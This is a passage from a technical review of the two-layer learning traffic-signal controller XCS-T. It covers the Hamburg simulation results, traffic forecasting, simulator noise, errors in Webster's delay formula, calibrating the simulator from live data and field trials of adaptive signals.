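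An interpolated plan is as untested as a stretched copy, and it could also fail the capacity check. If interpolation replaced the search, the junction would lose the protection of the simulator. It would make more sense to use an interpolated plan as a better stopgap while the offline layer looked for a tested plan.

### Building rules before they are needed

The offline layer could also search for rules before the traffic requires them. *A concept for proactive knowledge construction in self-learning autonomous systems* (Stein, Tomforde and colleagues, 2019) develops this idea for learning systems in general. It depends on finding "knowledge gaps". Reichhuber and Tomforde, summarising earlier work by Stein's group, describe these as situations that no rule covers or that only poorly performing rules cover. A situation covered only by a stretched copy that performed badly would therefore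 count as a gap.

Filling every gap is impossible at a large junction. Suppose each of K3's ten flows could range from 0 to 600 vehicles an hour, and each rule covered a range of 120 for each flow. Each flow would then have five ranges, which makes almost 9.8 million combinations. At five minutes per search, testing a plan for each combination would take about 93 years. The flows at a junction depend on each other, so most of these combinations never occur, and the learner has to select the ones worth testing.

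Active learning offers methods for choosing which situations to simulate. Usually, a learner selects the most informative examples for an expert to label. In a two-layer system, the simulator could replace the expert and evaluate plans for the selected situations. *Uncertainty sampling* selects the situations about which the learner is least certain, such as those where its rules have rarely been used. *Query by committee* trains several models on different parts of the data and selects the cases where their predictions differ most.

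Reichhuber and Tomforde note that these methods normally choose among individual examples, while each rule in a classifier system covers a whole block of situations. To use them, the learner would first have to turn its rules into a continuous map of how well it knows each region. They also suggest asking a human user for feedback on unfamiliar conditions or alternative rules, possibly with a limit on the number of questions.

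There is little evidence that building rules before they are needed helps. The doctoral thesis *Interpolation-Assisted Evolutionary Rule-Based Machine Learning* (2019) covers interpolation and active learning and includes a first method for building rules proactively. But in 2022, Reichhuber and Tomforde still called proactive rule building a concept that nobody had put into practice.

*The Next Level of Long-Term Agent Autonomy* (Grosinger, 2025) takes up the idea outside organic computing. It discusses software agents and robots that acquire knowledge and abilities before they need them, but it is a conceptual paper with no experimental results. Research also continues on evolutionary rule-based learning, the field to which XCS belongs, and Schönberner and Shiraishi review its publications from 2024 to 2026.

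### Forecasting the traffic

The offline layer could use a traffic forecast to choose which situations to prepare for. Prothmann describes forecasting by extending the latest trend and by using historical data. The historical method groups past days with similar traffic into classes, each with a typical course of flows over the day. It then compares today's measurements at the junction with these classes and uses the best match to predict the coming hours. He expected this method to help with recurring changes such as the rush hour.

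In *Towards a decentralized intelligent traffic management system*, Sommer proposed sending predicted flows to the offline layer instead of current ones, so the search could finish by the time the traffic arrived and the junction would need fewer stopgaps. Sommer expected the greatest benefit while the system was new and had few rules, but the paper is a work plan without results.

In a separate study, *Using a Neural Network for Forecasting in an Organic Traffic Control Management System*, Sommer, Tomforde and Hähner tested the forecasting itself by training small neural networks on traffic counts from a junction in Hamburg. Each network received the last five flows, measured at five-minute intervals, and predicted the flow five minutes ahead. The best one was an Elman network, which keeps a short memory of its previous states. Training it to also output the flows just before and after the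 target flow reduced its typical error from 54.9 to 48.9 vehicles an hour.

| Day | Typical error (root mean square) | Error as reported in per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Monday to Thursday | 48.9 vehicles/h | 4.6% |
| Friday | 47.4 vehicles/h | 4.5% |
| Saturday | 32.1 vehicles/h | 3.0% |
| Sunday | 30.9 vehicles/h | 2.9% |

The percentages make the relative error look much smaller than it is in lighter traffic. They match the errors divided by the highest flow in the data, 1,050 vehicles an hour. At 300 vehicles an hour, an error of 49 is about 16%. The authors compared their network with other neural networks and an earlier result, but not with the simplest forecast, that the flow will stay the same.

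It is also unclear whether this accuracy would be enough for preparing rules. With a tolerance of 60 vehicles per hour per lane, an error of 49 uses up most of the tolerance for a single-lane group, and at K3 ten flows have to match at once. If the errors for all ten groups were of this size, normally distributed and independent, a rule prepared for the forecast would match the actual traffic only about 8% of the time with one lane per group and about 87% with two. Groups with little traffic would probably have smaller errors, so these figures only illustrate how much the match rate depends on the tolerance.

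Sommer and colleagues ran their test outside the traffic controller and left the integration for later, so the test does not show whether the forecasts reduce the use of stretched rules. They trained the network on typical weeks, which teaches it little about accidents or football matches. They suggest training it further on incident data, but that would help only with events similar to those in the data.

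## What the traffic-signal experiments showed

Prothmann tested the complete controller on simulation models of two junctions in Hamburg and compared it with the signal plans in use there. Average delay fell by about 14 to 17% at the smaller junction and by about 20 to 23% at the larger one. Most of this gain appeared on the first day, when the controller started without any rules. But he did not test a controller that tries untested rules on the street, so the results don't show how much harm the offline layer prevented.

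### How the test worked

K7, the smaller junction, has three arms and seven signal groups for motor traffic. K3 has four arms, ten such groups and heavier traffic. Prothmann used detailed site plans to model both junctions in AIMSUN, which simulates each vehicle individually. The simulated traffic was based on a census from a regular workday, which counted the cars and trucks making each turn in 15-minute intervals. Each simulated day ran from 6 a.m. to 7 p.m.

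He simulated ten sets of three consecutive days. Each set had its own random seeds, the numbers that determine chance events such as when vehicles arrive. The controller started the first day with no rules and carried what it learned into the next two. All three days used the same census counts, so their traffic differed only by chance.

The field plans came from the Hamburg road authority. Each junction has one plan for the morning and one for the afternoon, and a clock switches between them at noon. The learning controller kept the phase order of these plans and complied with minimum durations.

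The simulated junction ran in real time during a search, without pausing for it to finish. The controller ran on a single core of a 2.5 GHz processor.

Prothmann ran the experiment twice at each junction. The offline layer evaluated its candidate plans with Webster's delay formula in one run and with AIMSUN in the other.

### Results over three days

The table shows how far the average delay fell compared with the field plans.

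| Junction and evaluator | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K7, Webster's formula | 13.7% | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| K7, simulator | 15.4% | 16.1% | 16.6% |
| K3, Webster's formula | 20.9% | 20.5% | 21.2% |
| K3, simulator | 20.8% | 21.1% | 23.2% |

In the earlier tests of the controller's settings, vehicles at K3 had an average delay of 23 seconds between 6 a.m. and noon. If the morning gain was about the same as the whole-day gain, the average delay under the field plans would have been about 29 seconds, so the controller saved about six seconds per vehicle.

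The first day matters most for the question of safe learning. If the third day represents a trained controller, the extra delay on the first day compared with the third is a rough measure of the delay added by starting from nothing. The added delay was about 1.4% at K7 with either evaluator. At K3 it was 0.4% with the formula and 3.1% with the simulator. These figures assume that the field plans caused the same delay every day, and they may be slightly too low because the controller was still creating rules on the third day.

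Some of the differences between days may be due to chance. With the formula at K3, the second day was slightly worse than the first, and Prothmann reports no significance test for such small changes. But two more days of practice clearly added little. When the controller first used the offline layer's plans, they already beat the field plans.

The simulator's contribution is harder to determine. At K7 the reduction was about 1.7 percentage points larger with the simulator than with the formula. Prothmann considers two reasons, that the simulator ranks plans more accurately and that the street in the test was itself an AIMSUN simulation. He thinks the more likely reason is that the simulator-based runs made more searches on the first day and could store more rules (300 at K7 instead of 200), so they divided the traffic more finely. At K3, where the limit was 400 instead of 200, the two versions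 performed almost equally until the third day.

The good results on the first day therefore depended on evaluating plans before use. Simulation may not have been necessary, because a formula that takes far less computing time gave nearly the same result.

### Good and bad hours

The gain varied over the day. At K7 the controller quickly reduced the delay in the quiet period before the morning peak. The field plan in force then suits heavy traffic, so it performs poorly in light traffic. The controller was only slightly better during the peak, but clearly better for the rest of the morning. Its advantage disappeared at noon, when the field plans switched on schedule, but the controller soon recovered and handled the afternoon peaks well.

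At K3 the controller was ahead for nearly the whole day, apart from its slight disadvantage at the start of the morning peak.

The controller improved on the field plans most in traffic they suited poorly. When morning traffic was heaviest or rising fastest, it did only slightly better or slightly worse than they did. This pattern is less reassuring for safety than the reverse would be, because a bad plan causes longer queues in heavy traffic than in light traffic.

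The 6 a.m. start also helped. The roads are fairly quiet then, so the controller could make its first searches and use its first stopgap plans when mistakes would do little harm. By the time the peak arrived, it already had a set of rules. Prothmann did not test a start without rules in the middle of the rush hour, which could happen if a fault erased a controller's memory.

### Fewer searches after the first day

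The number of searches fell sharply after the first day:

| Junction and evaluator | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| K7, Webster's formula | 84.7 | 37.6 | 37.5 |
| K7, simulator | 130.9 | 34.7 | 29.2 |
| K3, Webster's formula | 99.4 | 59.8 | 58.5 |
| K3, simulator | 145.1 | 49.8 | 32.6 |

In the simulator-based runs, searches fell by 73% at K7 and 66% at K3 between the first and second days. By the third day each junction needed two or three searches an hour, down from ten or eleven on the first day. Part of this drop comes from widened rules.

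With the formula, the number of searches hardly changed between the second and third days. The population was full, and the live layer deleted rules, some of which may have covered traffic that later came back. Prothmann expects a higher limit would have further reduced the searches at K7.

New situations kept appearing even though the census counts were the same every day, partly because vehicles arrive at random. Changing the signal plan also affects how many vehicles cross the stop line, which changes the measured flows. A controller of this kind therefore never finishes exploring, although it explores less and less.

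The experiment also covered only an ordinary workday, with no football match, accident or closed road, so it did not test the controller on the unforeseen traffic that motivated the scheme. The first day shows that the controller can cope with traffic that is new to it. But the flows changed in the usual pattern, so there was often a rule for fairly similar traffic to use as a stopgap. After an accident, the nearest rule might be much less suitable.

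### Were the field plans a fair comparison?

The field plans are a realistic baseline because Hamburg uses them. Comparing the learning controller with them shows whether drivers would be better off if the city installed it. The comparison is less suitable for judging the learning itself, because the controller also had other advantages over the field plans.

Prothmann assumes that both junctions have extra detectors to measure the traffic flows for the adaptive system, while the field plans in the simulation followed a clock and used no detectors. Part of the system's gain over the field plans may therefore come simply from reacting to traffic, which simpler controllers can also do.

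The simulated field plans at K3 were also less flexible than the real ones. The real junction uses six detectors to adjust the green times of some signal groups. Prothmann could not simulate this because AIMSUN needed a plug-in that was not available. Instead, he gave these groups their longest permitted green time in every cycle. He expects only a minor effect, since at most four groups are involved. But a group that always gets its longest green takes time from the others even when it has few vehicles, so the reduction of 20 to 23% at K3 is probably somewhat too high.

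Finally, the controller could choose among hundreds of plans, while there were only two field plans. An engineer with the same census could have used the same evolutionary search to calculate a plan for each hour and switched between them by clock. On three days with identical census counts, such a timetable might have done about as well as the learning controller. Comparing the two would have shown how much the junction gains from learning in service rather than from better planning beforehand.

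### Average delay and the worst case

A low average delay does not rule out a few very bad decisions. The fixed phase order and minimum durations enforced the hard constraints, but Prothmann sets no maximum acceptable delay, so his results cannot show how often delays were unacceptably long.

His graphs plot the delay over the day, averaged across ten runs, with bars from the 25th to the 75th percentile. The bars therefore leave out the two or three worst runs at each point in time.

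This could hide a brief but large increase in delay. With the recommended settings, the controller makes about 325 decisions a day at K3. Suppose that in one of the ten runs it chooses a plan that triples the delay, from 25 to 75 seconds, until the next decision two or three minutes later. If traffic is even over the day, the average rises by 0.15 seconds for that day and by 0.015 seconds over all ten runs. The percentile bars would not show the increase either.

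The results are averages over vehicles, so they also leave out waiting times for pedestrians and cyclists, even though 15 of the 25 signal groups at K3 do not serve motor traffic. The minimum phase durations protect pedestrians and cyclists from signals that are too short, but not from long waits when the cycle is long.

Prothmann could have measured the worst cases. He points out that an evaluation after the run can use every statistic the simulator provides, including fuel consumption and emissions, which the controller cannot measure on the street. Those statistics could also show the longest queue on each lane, how many decisions led to a longer delay than the field plans would have caused with the same arrivals, and how much longer those delays were.

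The results support a limited conclusion about safety. On an ordinary workday, learning from scratch left drivers no worse off on average than the field plans did, and the worst period that Prothmann describes was only slightly worse than under those plans. It is unknown how bad the worst single decision was.

### No comparison with live exploration

Measuring how much harm the offline layer prevents would require running an ordinary XCS on the same junctions and letting it try random signal plans. Prothmann did not run this experiment, though it would not have put any drivers at risk because his street was a simulation.

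No such comparison seems to have appeared elsewhere. *Restricted on-line learning in real-world systems* (Tomforde, Brameshuber and colleagues, 2011) evaluated the general scheme on mathematical functions instead of junctions. If anyone has run ordinary XCS on this traffic task, the results are most likely in Stein and colleagues' 2016 paper on unforeseen traffic or in the thesis *Interpolation-Assisted Evolutionary Rule-Based Machine Learning*, which applies its interpolation methods to traffic lights.

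Earlier experiments with classifier systems at simple two-phase junctions do not fill the gap. According to Prothmann, Cao and colleagues showed that a ZCS controller outperformed signals that switch at random, which is a very low standard. Such studies also usually let the controller explore in a separate learning phase before evaluation, so their results leave out the delays during exploration.

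A rough calculation suggests that the harm could be large in heavy traffic. The example junction has two signal groups with one lane each, and 60 seconds of green to divide between them in each 70-second cycle. Each lane could pass 1,800 vehicles in an hour of constant green. If a learner divides the green at random but gives each group at least 5 seconds, half of the possible divisions leave a growing queue when 600 vehicles an hour arrive at one group and 300 at the other. With 900 and 500 vehicles, 89% do. In that heavier traffic, an XCS that picks at random in half its trials would choose such a plan in about 44% of all its trials.

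This supports Prothmann's argument that random plans on the street would be harmful. But the same calculation shows that much of the harm can be avoided without a simulator, because the capacity check that the live layer applies to widened rules would reject every one of these overloaded plans. The check would still accept plans that only just clear the traffic and cause long delays, and evaluating the delay helps with those.

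A better experiment would therefore compare XCS-T with two exploring versions of XCS, one that could try any legal plan and one that could try only plans that pass the capacity check. The difference between these two versions would show how much the check helps, and XCS-T's remaining advantage over the version with the check would show how much the offline search adds. Another run with XCS-T's score corrections switched off would show whether the live layer's learning has any effect over three days.

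### A comparison from another task

Richter did compare XCS with and without a simulation layer, but in a computer model of a chicken cage rather than on traffic signals. In the model, chickens gather around a wounded bird and may peck it to death, and a burst of noise scatters them. The controller observes how tightly the chickens cluster and learns which of 15 combinations of noise length and loudness to use.

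When ordinary XCS encountered an unfamiliar situation in this task, it created a rule for each of the 15 actions and gave them all the same low starting prediction. Richter's two-layer version tried each action once in an exact copy of the simulated cage, then set each rule's starting prediction according to how many chickens died.

Over 20 runs, the simulation layer changed the number of deaths by only one or two per 1,000 time steps. The two-layer version did slightly better at the beginning, when a simulator should help most, but Richter concludes that the experiment did not confirm the expected benefit.

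He gives several reasons. The measurements describe how the chickens cluster but not how badly they are wounded, so the same noise can have different effects in situations with identical measurements. A single simulation is therefore a poor guide. Several actions often received the same score, which left the live layer with no basis for choosing between them. The starting predictions also lost their influence as XCS corrected them with live results.

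These results are not direct evidence against XCS-T. In Richter's version, all 15 actions entered the live system, even those that had done badly in the simulation. XCS-T receives only the best plan from each search, so the simulation has a much stronger effect on what happens at the junction. A wrong signal plan may also do more damage than a badly chosen noise.

One of his explanations could still apply to traffic. The measured flows do not include the queues already at the junction, just as the cluster measurements did not include the chickens' wounds. Two moments with the same flows can therefore need different signal plans, and a simulation based only on the flows cannot distinguish them.

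## Where the simulator's accuracy limited the scheme

The offline layer protects the junction only if plans that do well in the simulator also do well on the street. A plan can do well in the simulator but badly on the street because of random noise in the simulation, wrong traffic figures, or a wrong model of how vehicles and drivers behave. Prothmann measured the noise in detail, and he blamed wrong traffic figures for one weak spot in his results. His experiments provide little evidence about the effects of a wrong model, because his simulated street ran on the same software that tested the plans.

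### Random noise

AIMSUN, the simulator in these experiments, uses random numbers to decide when each vehicle arrives and how it moves, so the same signal plan has a slightly different average delay in every run. Prothmann simulated the morning field plan at K3 for four hours at a time. The standard deviation of the average delay was 0.16 seconds when the plan could clear the traffic and 1.03 seconds in oversaturated traffic, where vehicles arrive faster than the plan can clear them. In light traffic each green empties the queue, so a group of vehicles that arrives at a bad moment causes delay for one cycle, whereas at an overloaded junction the vehicles left over hold up everyone behind them for many cycles.

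The evolutionary search ranks plans by simulated delay and keeps the best, so noise matters when it reverses the order of two plans. Prothmann tested how often this happens with the morning plan and a slightly modified version. He simulated each plan for two hours with the same 100 random seeds and counted the pairs of runs that put the plans in the wrong order.

| Traffic at K3 | Delay, morning plan | Delay, modified plan | Wrong order, separate seeds | Wrong order, shared seed |
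|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light (11 a.m.) | 19.1 s | 19.5 s | 9.2% | 6.0% |
| Oversaturated (morning peak) | 33.3 s | 34.3 s | 29.2% | 8.0% |

The error rate in the peak is high because single results vary so much. The true difference between the plans is 1 second, but single results had a standard deviation of 1.58 seconds for one plan and 1.24 for the other. With separate seeds, the difference between one result from each plan therefore has a standard deviation of about 2 seconds (the square root of 1.58² + 1.24²). If the differences are normally distributed, the worse plan looks better 31% of the time, close to the measured 29.2%.

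A shared seed gives both plans the same pattern of arrivals, so an unusually large group of vehicles raises both delays and most of the effect cancels out in the comparison. An error rate of 8% corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.7 seconds, so the shared seed removed roughly two thirds of the scatter. It helped less in light traffic, probably because delay there depends more on whether a vehicle arrives on red, and the two plans show red at different times. The improvement from 9.2% to 6.0% could be due to chance, since the lower figure is only 6 wrong pairs out of 100.

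A search that uses one seed throughout may find a plan that suits only that seed's arrivals. Prothmann tested this by comparing a fixed seed with nine strategies that changed the seed every one, two or four generations (rounds of the search). He ran 50 searches with each strategy and simulated every winning plan with ten different seeds. The median delay was 21.07 seconds with the fixed seed and between 21.04 and 21.24 seconds with the others, so fixing the seed did not noticeably increase the delay.

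Noise can still spoil a search if the simulations are too short. When each one covered only half an hour of traffic, a quarter of the searches ended with a plan that caused a delay of 24.8 seconds or more. Simulating the last generation for longer lowered this figure to 21.5 seconds.

With adequate simulations, the remaining ranking errors are mostly between plans of similar quality. Choosing the wrong plan from the pair in the table would delay drivers by an extra 0.4 seconds in light traffic and 1 second in the peak.

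However, the live layer also needs the simulated delay as its first prediction of the delay under the new rule. A shared seed does not make this figure more accurate. If the seed happens to produce heavy arrivals, the simulated delay is too long for every candidate, so the ranking may be correct even though the predicted delay for the winner is wrong.

Leaving out the warm-up, which fills the empty simulated roads with traffic before the measurement begins, can cause a similar error. Prothmann omitted it from the searches because it did not improve the ranking. But he recommends a 30-minute warm-up in oversaturated traffic when the delay itself has to be correct. Without it, the queues are still building up during the measurement, so the measured delay is too low.

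The omission probably mattered little at K3. Prothmann examined 15 plans from the end of a search for the peak hour. All of them could clear the traffic, and the warm-up made no difference for such plans. The omission would matter at a junction where no plan can clear the traffic. The simulated delay there would also depend on the length of the run, because a queue that grows by 86 vehicles an hour contains about 65 vehicles after 45 minutes and 258 after three hours.

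### The accuracy of Webster's formula

Webster's formula has no random noise, but it makes systematic errors. To measure them, Prothmann established a reliable ranking of plans for the morning peak at K3 by simulating each plan 100 times for four hours. He then calculated the ranking error, the share of pairs of plans that an evaluation puts in the wrong order, for 50 random plans of widely varying quality and for the 15 similar plans from the end of a search.

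| Set of plans | Ranking error of the formula | Simulated time needed to do better |
|---|---|---|
| 50 random plans | 22.4% | 10 minutes |
| 15 similar plans | 22.9% | at least 75 minutes |

Random plans should be easier to rank, yet the formula did no better on them. Prothmann explains that it overestimates the delay when a signal group is nearly saturated. The cause is the term for random arrivals:

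x² / (2q (1 − x))

Here q is the flow in vehicles per second and x is the degree of saturation, the flow divided by the capacity. As x approaches 1, this term grows without limit. For a lane that can serve 617 vehicles an hour, it adds 26 seconds of delay at 90% of capacity, 55 seconds at 95% and 289 seconds at 99%. The formula does not apply to overloaded groups, so Prothmann calculated their delay as if they were at 99%. As a result, a group with slightly too much traffic receives nearly the same penalty as one with far too much.

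Despite these errors, the controller did almost as well with the formula as with the simulator in the three-day tests. One reason is that the ranking error counts all wrong pairs equally, even if the plans differ by a fraction of a second. The formula also makes many of its mistakes on overloaded plans, which a search normally discards early. Its speed helped make up for the remaining errors, because each search could evaluate about 1,550 plans, compared with roughly 300 with the simulator. When Prothmann tested the search on its own, this number was enough to find the best plan according to the formula in the vast majority of cases.

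The direction of the bias probably helped too. The formula exaggerates delay near capacity, which steers the search towards plans with spare green time, and that spare time is useful if more vehicles arrive than expected. An evaluator with the same ranking error that made nearly overloaded plans look good would be far more dangerous. The result at the two junctions therefore does not mean that every evaluator with a ranking error of 22% is good enough.

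The formula and the simulator also give different delays. For the peak-hour traffic at K3, Prothmann checked all feasible signal timings with the formula, and the best one had a delay of 26.0 seconds. His better simulation-based searches found plans with a median delay of about 21 seconds in AIMSUN. The gap of about 5 seconds is well above the 2 seconds that XCS-T tolerates in an accurate rule.

The live layer can get stuck with the first plan it tries if the formula's predictions are all too high and the layer measures delay independently of the formula. Suppose it corrects a rule's predicted delay from 26 seconds to the true value of 21. A later search finds a better plan, with a true delay of 19 seconds but a predicted delay of 24. Wherever both rules match, the live layer keeps choosing the older one, so it never measures the new plan's shorter delay.

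Webster's formula applies only to fixed green times, so the offline layer has to use the simulator for lights that respond directly to individual vehicles.

### Out-of-date traffic figures

The offline layer runs its simulator with traffic flows averaged over ten cycles, which lag behind the actual flows when traffic rises quickly. Prothmann blames this lag for the controller's weak performance at the start of the morning peak at K3.

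Suppose, for example, that the flow on a single lane rises by 10 vehicles an hour every minute. With 70-second cycles, the ten-cycle average is almost six minutes behind, so the live layer measures 400 vehicles an hour when 458 are arriving, and requests a search for a plan to suit 400. If the search takes five minutes, the measured flow is 450 and the real flow is 508 by the time the plan is ready. The new rule covers measured flows from 340 to 460, so it matches the measured 450, and the junction applies a plan optimised for 400 vehicles an hour to a flow of 508. If that plan gives the lane 24 seconds of green, the delay by Webster's formula is 22.5 seconds at 400 vehicles an hour and about 30 seconds at 508.

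The live layer then raises the rule's predicted delay, although the original estimate was right for the traffic in the simulation. Later, when the flow really is 400, the live layer may reject this plan and choose a worse one. When traffic is falling, the measured flows are too high instead, which is less dangerous because the chosen plan can usually clear more traffic than is arriving.

Queues also distort the input, because stop-line detectors do not count the vehicles still waiting. If 600 vehicles arrive each hour but the current plan can serve only 514, a search tests its candidate plans with 514. The junction may still recover, because a good plan for 514 vehicles usually leaves some spare green time. But the simulated delay will be too low, because the simulation has too few arrivals and starts without the existing queue.

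A more realistic simulator would not correct any of these errors, since it would still receive the wrong flows.

### The same simulator on both sides

In the simulation-based tests, one copy of AIMSUN represented the street and another evaluated plans for the offline layer. Prothmann recognised that the second copy might resemble the first too closely, so he gave it different random seeds and only the flows that detectors had measured on the simulated street, not the demand programmed into the model. He also restricted the live layer to data that detectors at a real junction could supply.

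These precautions made the available information more realistic, but both copies still moved vehicles according to the same rules. Prothmann also did not calibrate the models, that is, adjust their parameters until simulated traffic matched measurements from the junctions. He considered this justifiable because he wanted to evaluate the controller's ability to adapt and learn, not to design the best controller for a particular junction. He also noted that researchers and practitioners widely use AIMSUN to evaluate traffic signals, and he expected his findings to carry over to real junctions with sufficient accuracy.

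This justification is reasonable for some of his results, such as whether the live layer can store and reuse plans, which depends little on exactly how drivers behave. It is weaker for the claim that testing in a simulator makes learning safe, because that claim depends on how well the simulator predicts what happens on a street it does not copy.

For example, suppose the simulator assumes that a lane can pass 1,800 vehicles in an hour of constant green, but real drivers start more slowly and only 1,600 get through. With 24 seconds of green in a 70-second cycle, the lane can serve 617 vehicles an hour in the simulator and 549 on the street. If 580 arrive each hour, the simulated lane can clear them, but the real queue grows by about 31 vehicles an hour. The capacity check for widened rules would also miss the problem if it used 1,800. This kind of error cannot occur when the same model represents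 both the simulator and the street.

The test also could not show whether the live layer can compensate for a wrong model. The scheme relies on that layer to correct predictions that prove wrong on the street, but in this test the model's predictions needed very little correction.

The runs with Webster's formula come closest to testing a wrong model, because the formula and the simulated street calculate delay differently. The controller performed well in those runs, which is encouraging, but the formula errs mainly on the side of caution. It also requires a capacity for each lane as input, and if those capacities were right for the simulated street, these runs again left out the most dangerous error.

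The lack of calibration may also have affected the comparison with the Hamburg field plans. Those plans were made for the real junctions, whereas the learning controller adapted to AIMSUN's simulated drivers. If real and simulated drivers behave differently, the field plans were at a disadvantage, and the measured gain is too high by an unknown amount. Prothmann could have tested the effect of a wrong model with little effort by changing the driver parameters in only one of the two copies.

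*A SUMO-Based Digital Twin for Evaluation of Conventional and Electric Vehicle Networks* (2025) still uses the same open-source traffic simulator, SUMO, both as a substitute for the real roads and as the digital twin that models them. As in Hamburg, the twin receives less information than the simulation that stands in for the roads. The paper presents the shared simulator as an advantage because it keeps traffic behaviour consistent. This makes comparisons easier but also hides errors in the model.

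### What happens when the two sides differ

In *Sim2Signal*, Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) tested how differences between the simulator and the street affect controllers. They trained controllers in one environment and then ran them in another that stood in for the real street. For the tests of vehicle behaviour, they trained in the CityFlow simulator and used SUMO as the street. They first adjusted the two environments until a controller achieved similar travel times in both, then introduced one kind of difference at a time. The tests covered 33 such settings on ten road networks from five real locations.

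The study's controllers used neural networks that learn from rewards and choose a new signal phase every ten seconds. XCS-T instead selects a complete plan and keeps it for at least two cycles, so its losses may differ in size. The study is still useful for comparing the kinds of error.

| Difference between simulator and street | How the researchers created it | Effect without countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
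| Late response | A chosen phase starts 20 to 60 seconds late | Largest typical loss |
| Faulty or limited sensors | Random errors, failed detectors, or a view of only 10 to 100 metres of road | Medium; the short view was worst and failed detectors did least harm |
| Different vehicle behaviour | Rain, snow, or light and heavy vehicle loads | Medium |
| Forbidden phase changes | Minimum greens and fixed sequences apply only on the street | Among the smallest losses |

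XCS-T largely avoids the last of these problems because its plans keep to the permitted phase order and minimum durations from the outset. It is more prone to late responses because its plans, although they take effect almost at once, are based on flow data that is several minutes old.

Al Rafi and colleagues found that the best remedy for late responses was to predict what the traffic would be when the decision took effect. The prediction methods recovered most of the loss, even though they assumed a 20-second delay and the real one was up to 60 seconds. Training a controller with the delay, but letting it act on current observations, helped much less. This supports giving the offline layer a forecast instead of past flows, although XCS-T would have to predict minutes ahead instead of seconds.

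No remedy for differences in vehicle behaviour worked on every network. Estimating the changed parameters and training with many different parameter values each recovered about the same amount of lost performance on average, but a method that helped on one network could reduce performance on another. A two-layer system could apply the second approach by testing each candidate plan with several kinds of drivers and choosing one that does reasonably well with all of them. On this evidence, that would be worth trying but could not guarantee a safe plan.

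The largest losses tended to occur on congested networks. A small mistake about driver behaviour or demand can leave a queue when a network is near capacity, but has less effect in light traffic. AIMSUN's noise was also greatest, and Webster's formula least accurate, in heavy traffic.

These results come from simulations. Al Rafi and colleagues chose the errors themselves, introduced each kind separately and left out pedestrians, so they could not measure how much either simulator differed from a real street. Each value they report for a network and setting comes from a single run, so small differences are uncertain.

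### Calibrating the simulator from live data

Calibration could make the offline simulator match real traffic more closely, but it takes a lot of work. *The Calibration Illusion in Traffic Microsimulation* (Hickert, Samaei and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of 180 to 4,500 working hours for a single motorway model, including data collection and model building. A junction is much smaller, so it should take less time. But a city has many junctions, and the organic controller was meant to spare engineers the work of preparing signal plans. Spending weeks calibrating each simulator would undo much of that benefit.

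Automatic methods are meant to reduce the effort of calibration. Many use a genetic algorithm, a relative of the evolutionary search in the offline layer, to find parameters that reproduce measured traffic. Hickert and colleagues argue that these methods are less automatic than they appear, because researchers choose the parameter ranges by hand, exclude parameters they think unimportant and use local knowledge to tune the starting conditions. Researchers rarely document this work. The criticism concerns motorways, but a controller calibrating itself at a junction would have to make the same choices without an expert.

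Several recent projects adjust simulators with measured data. They correct different things, and not all of them would help the offline layer equally.

*Hyperlocal urban NO2 hotspot modeling driven by microscopic traffic data* (2026) describes a system that models air pollution in Leipzig. It uses road detectors to adjust the flows and speeds in a SUMO model of the city while the model runs. On average, the software had to fill in about 10% of the detector data. When a few minutes were missing, it could estimate them from measurements taken earlier that day. The offline layer would need a similar method, because a failed detector that reported an empty road would lead it to optimise for the wrong traffic conditions.

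The organic scheme already sets the simulator to the measured flows before each search, so updating the flows would add little. The scheme's main omission is driver behaviour. *BigSUMO* (2026) shows one way to correct this. It uses recorded vehicle movements to find how fast people actually drive, especially after a light turns green, whereas SUMO by default keeps vehicles at the speed limit. *Automatic Calibration of Mesoscopic Traffic Simulation Using Vehicle Trajectory Data* (2025) uses vehicle movements to calibrate both the traffic demand and the road network's capacity in a less detailed simulation of the City of Birmingham. The method is meant to work even if only a small share of vehicles supply data.

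Many signal-control studies still use accurate traffic counts but uncalibrated models of driver behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) models a junction in Kuwait using its real layout and hourly traffic counts, but leaves several parameters at the simulator's default values. It acknowledges that the most rigorous check would compare simulated queues, delays and discharge rates with measurements at the junction, but the necessary data were not available. The models of the Hamburg junctions had much the same weakness 15 years earlier.

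The discharge rate, the number of vehicles that leave a queue per hour of green, would be a good starting point for the offline layer. Stop-line detectors could measure it whenever the queue lasts the whole green. In 24 seconds of green, a lane passes 12 vehicles at 1,800 an hour and between 10 and 11 at 1,600, so the difference should become clear after a few dozen cycles. The system could then use the measured rate to correct both the simulator and the capacity check. This would improve every future search, whereas the correction in XCS-T improves only the rules that the junction has already used.

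### Trials on real roads

There seems to be no published account of XCS-T controlling a real junction. Prothmann only outlines what an installation would require.

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested another adaptive controller, VITAL, in real traffic in 2016 at Tostmannplatz, a complex junction in Braunschweig. One version controls the lights according to how much time vehicles lose. Magnetic sensors in the approach lanes supplied the data, and DLR's *Braunschweig test field* reports that road users lost less time than under the original control. VITAL later moved to a busy junction in Hamburg, its first urban site. DLR's *Hamburg test field* says that conditions there differed from those at earlier sites because of the nearby traffic lights and the needs of pedestrians and cyclists. A model of a single junction that measures only vehicle delay leaves out both factors.

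Researchers have also field-tested max-pressure control, which gives green to the streams with the most traffic waiting compared with the roads they lead into. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (2026) describes a 2020 trial in which Dixit and colleagues tested a controller inspired by this method at seven junctions in India and Indonesia. The largest reductions in delay on individual approaches ranged from 12% to 30%. These are best cases, so they are not comparable with the average reductions in the Hamburg simulations. In 2025, Zoabi and Haddad reported shorter queues at a junction in Nesher, Israel, with a controller that kept the existing phase order and minimum green times, as XCS-T does. According to the review, however, most max-pressure studies still use simulations, and large, long-term field trials are scarce.

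A city could check the offline simulator at a real junction without letting the learning controller switch any lights. The junction would keep its existing plan, and engineers would compare the actual delay with the delay the simulator predicted from the measured flows. This would reveal errors in the model and in the traffic figures at no risk to drivers. It would be a less reliable guide to the simulator's accuracy on new plans, especially those with much shorter greens than the junction has ever used.

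## Results in communication networks, robots and mathematical test functions

The researchers who built the traffic controller also used the two layers to tune communication protocols and to develop behaviour for flying robots. In the best-documented network experiment, the protocol performed about 8% better under this control than with its standard settings. In the robot project, no robot flew using a behaviour that the offline layer had produced.

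### From signal plans to protocol settings

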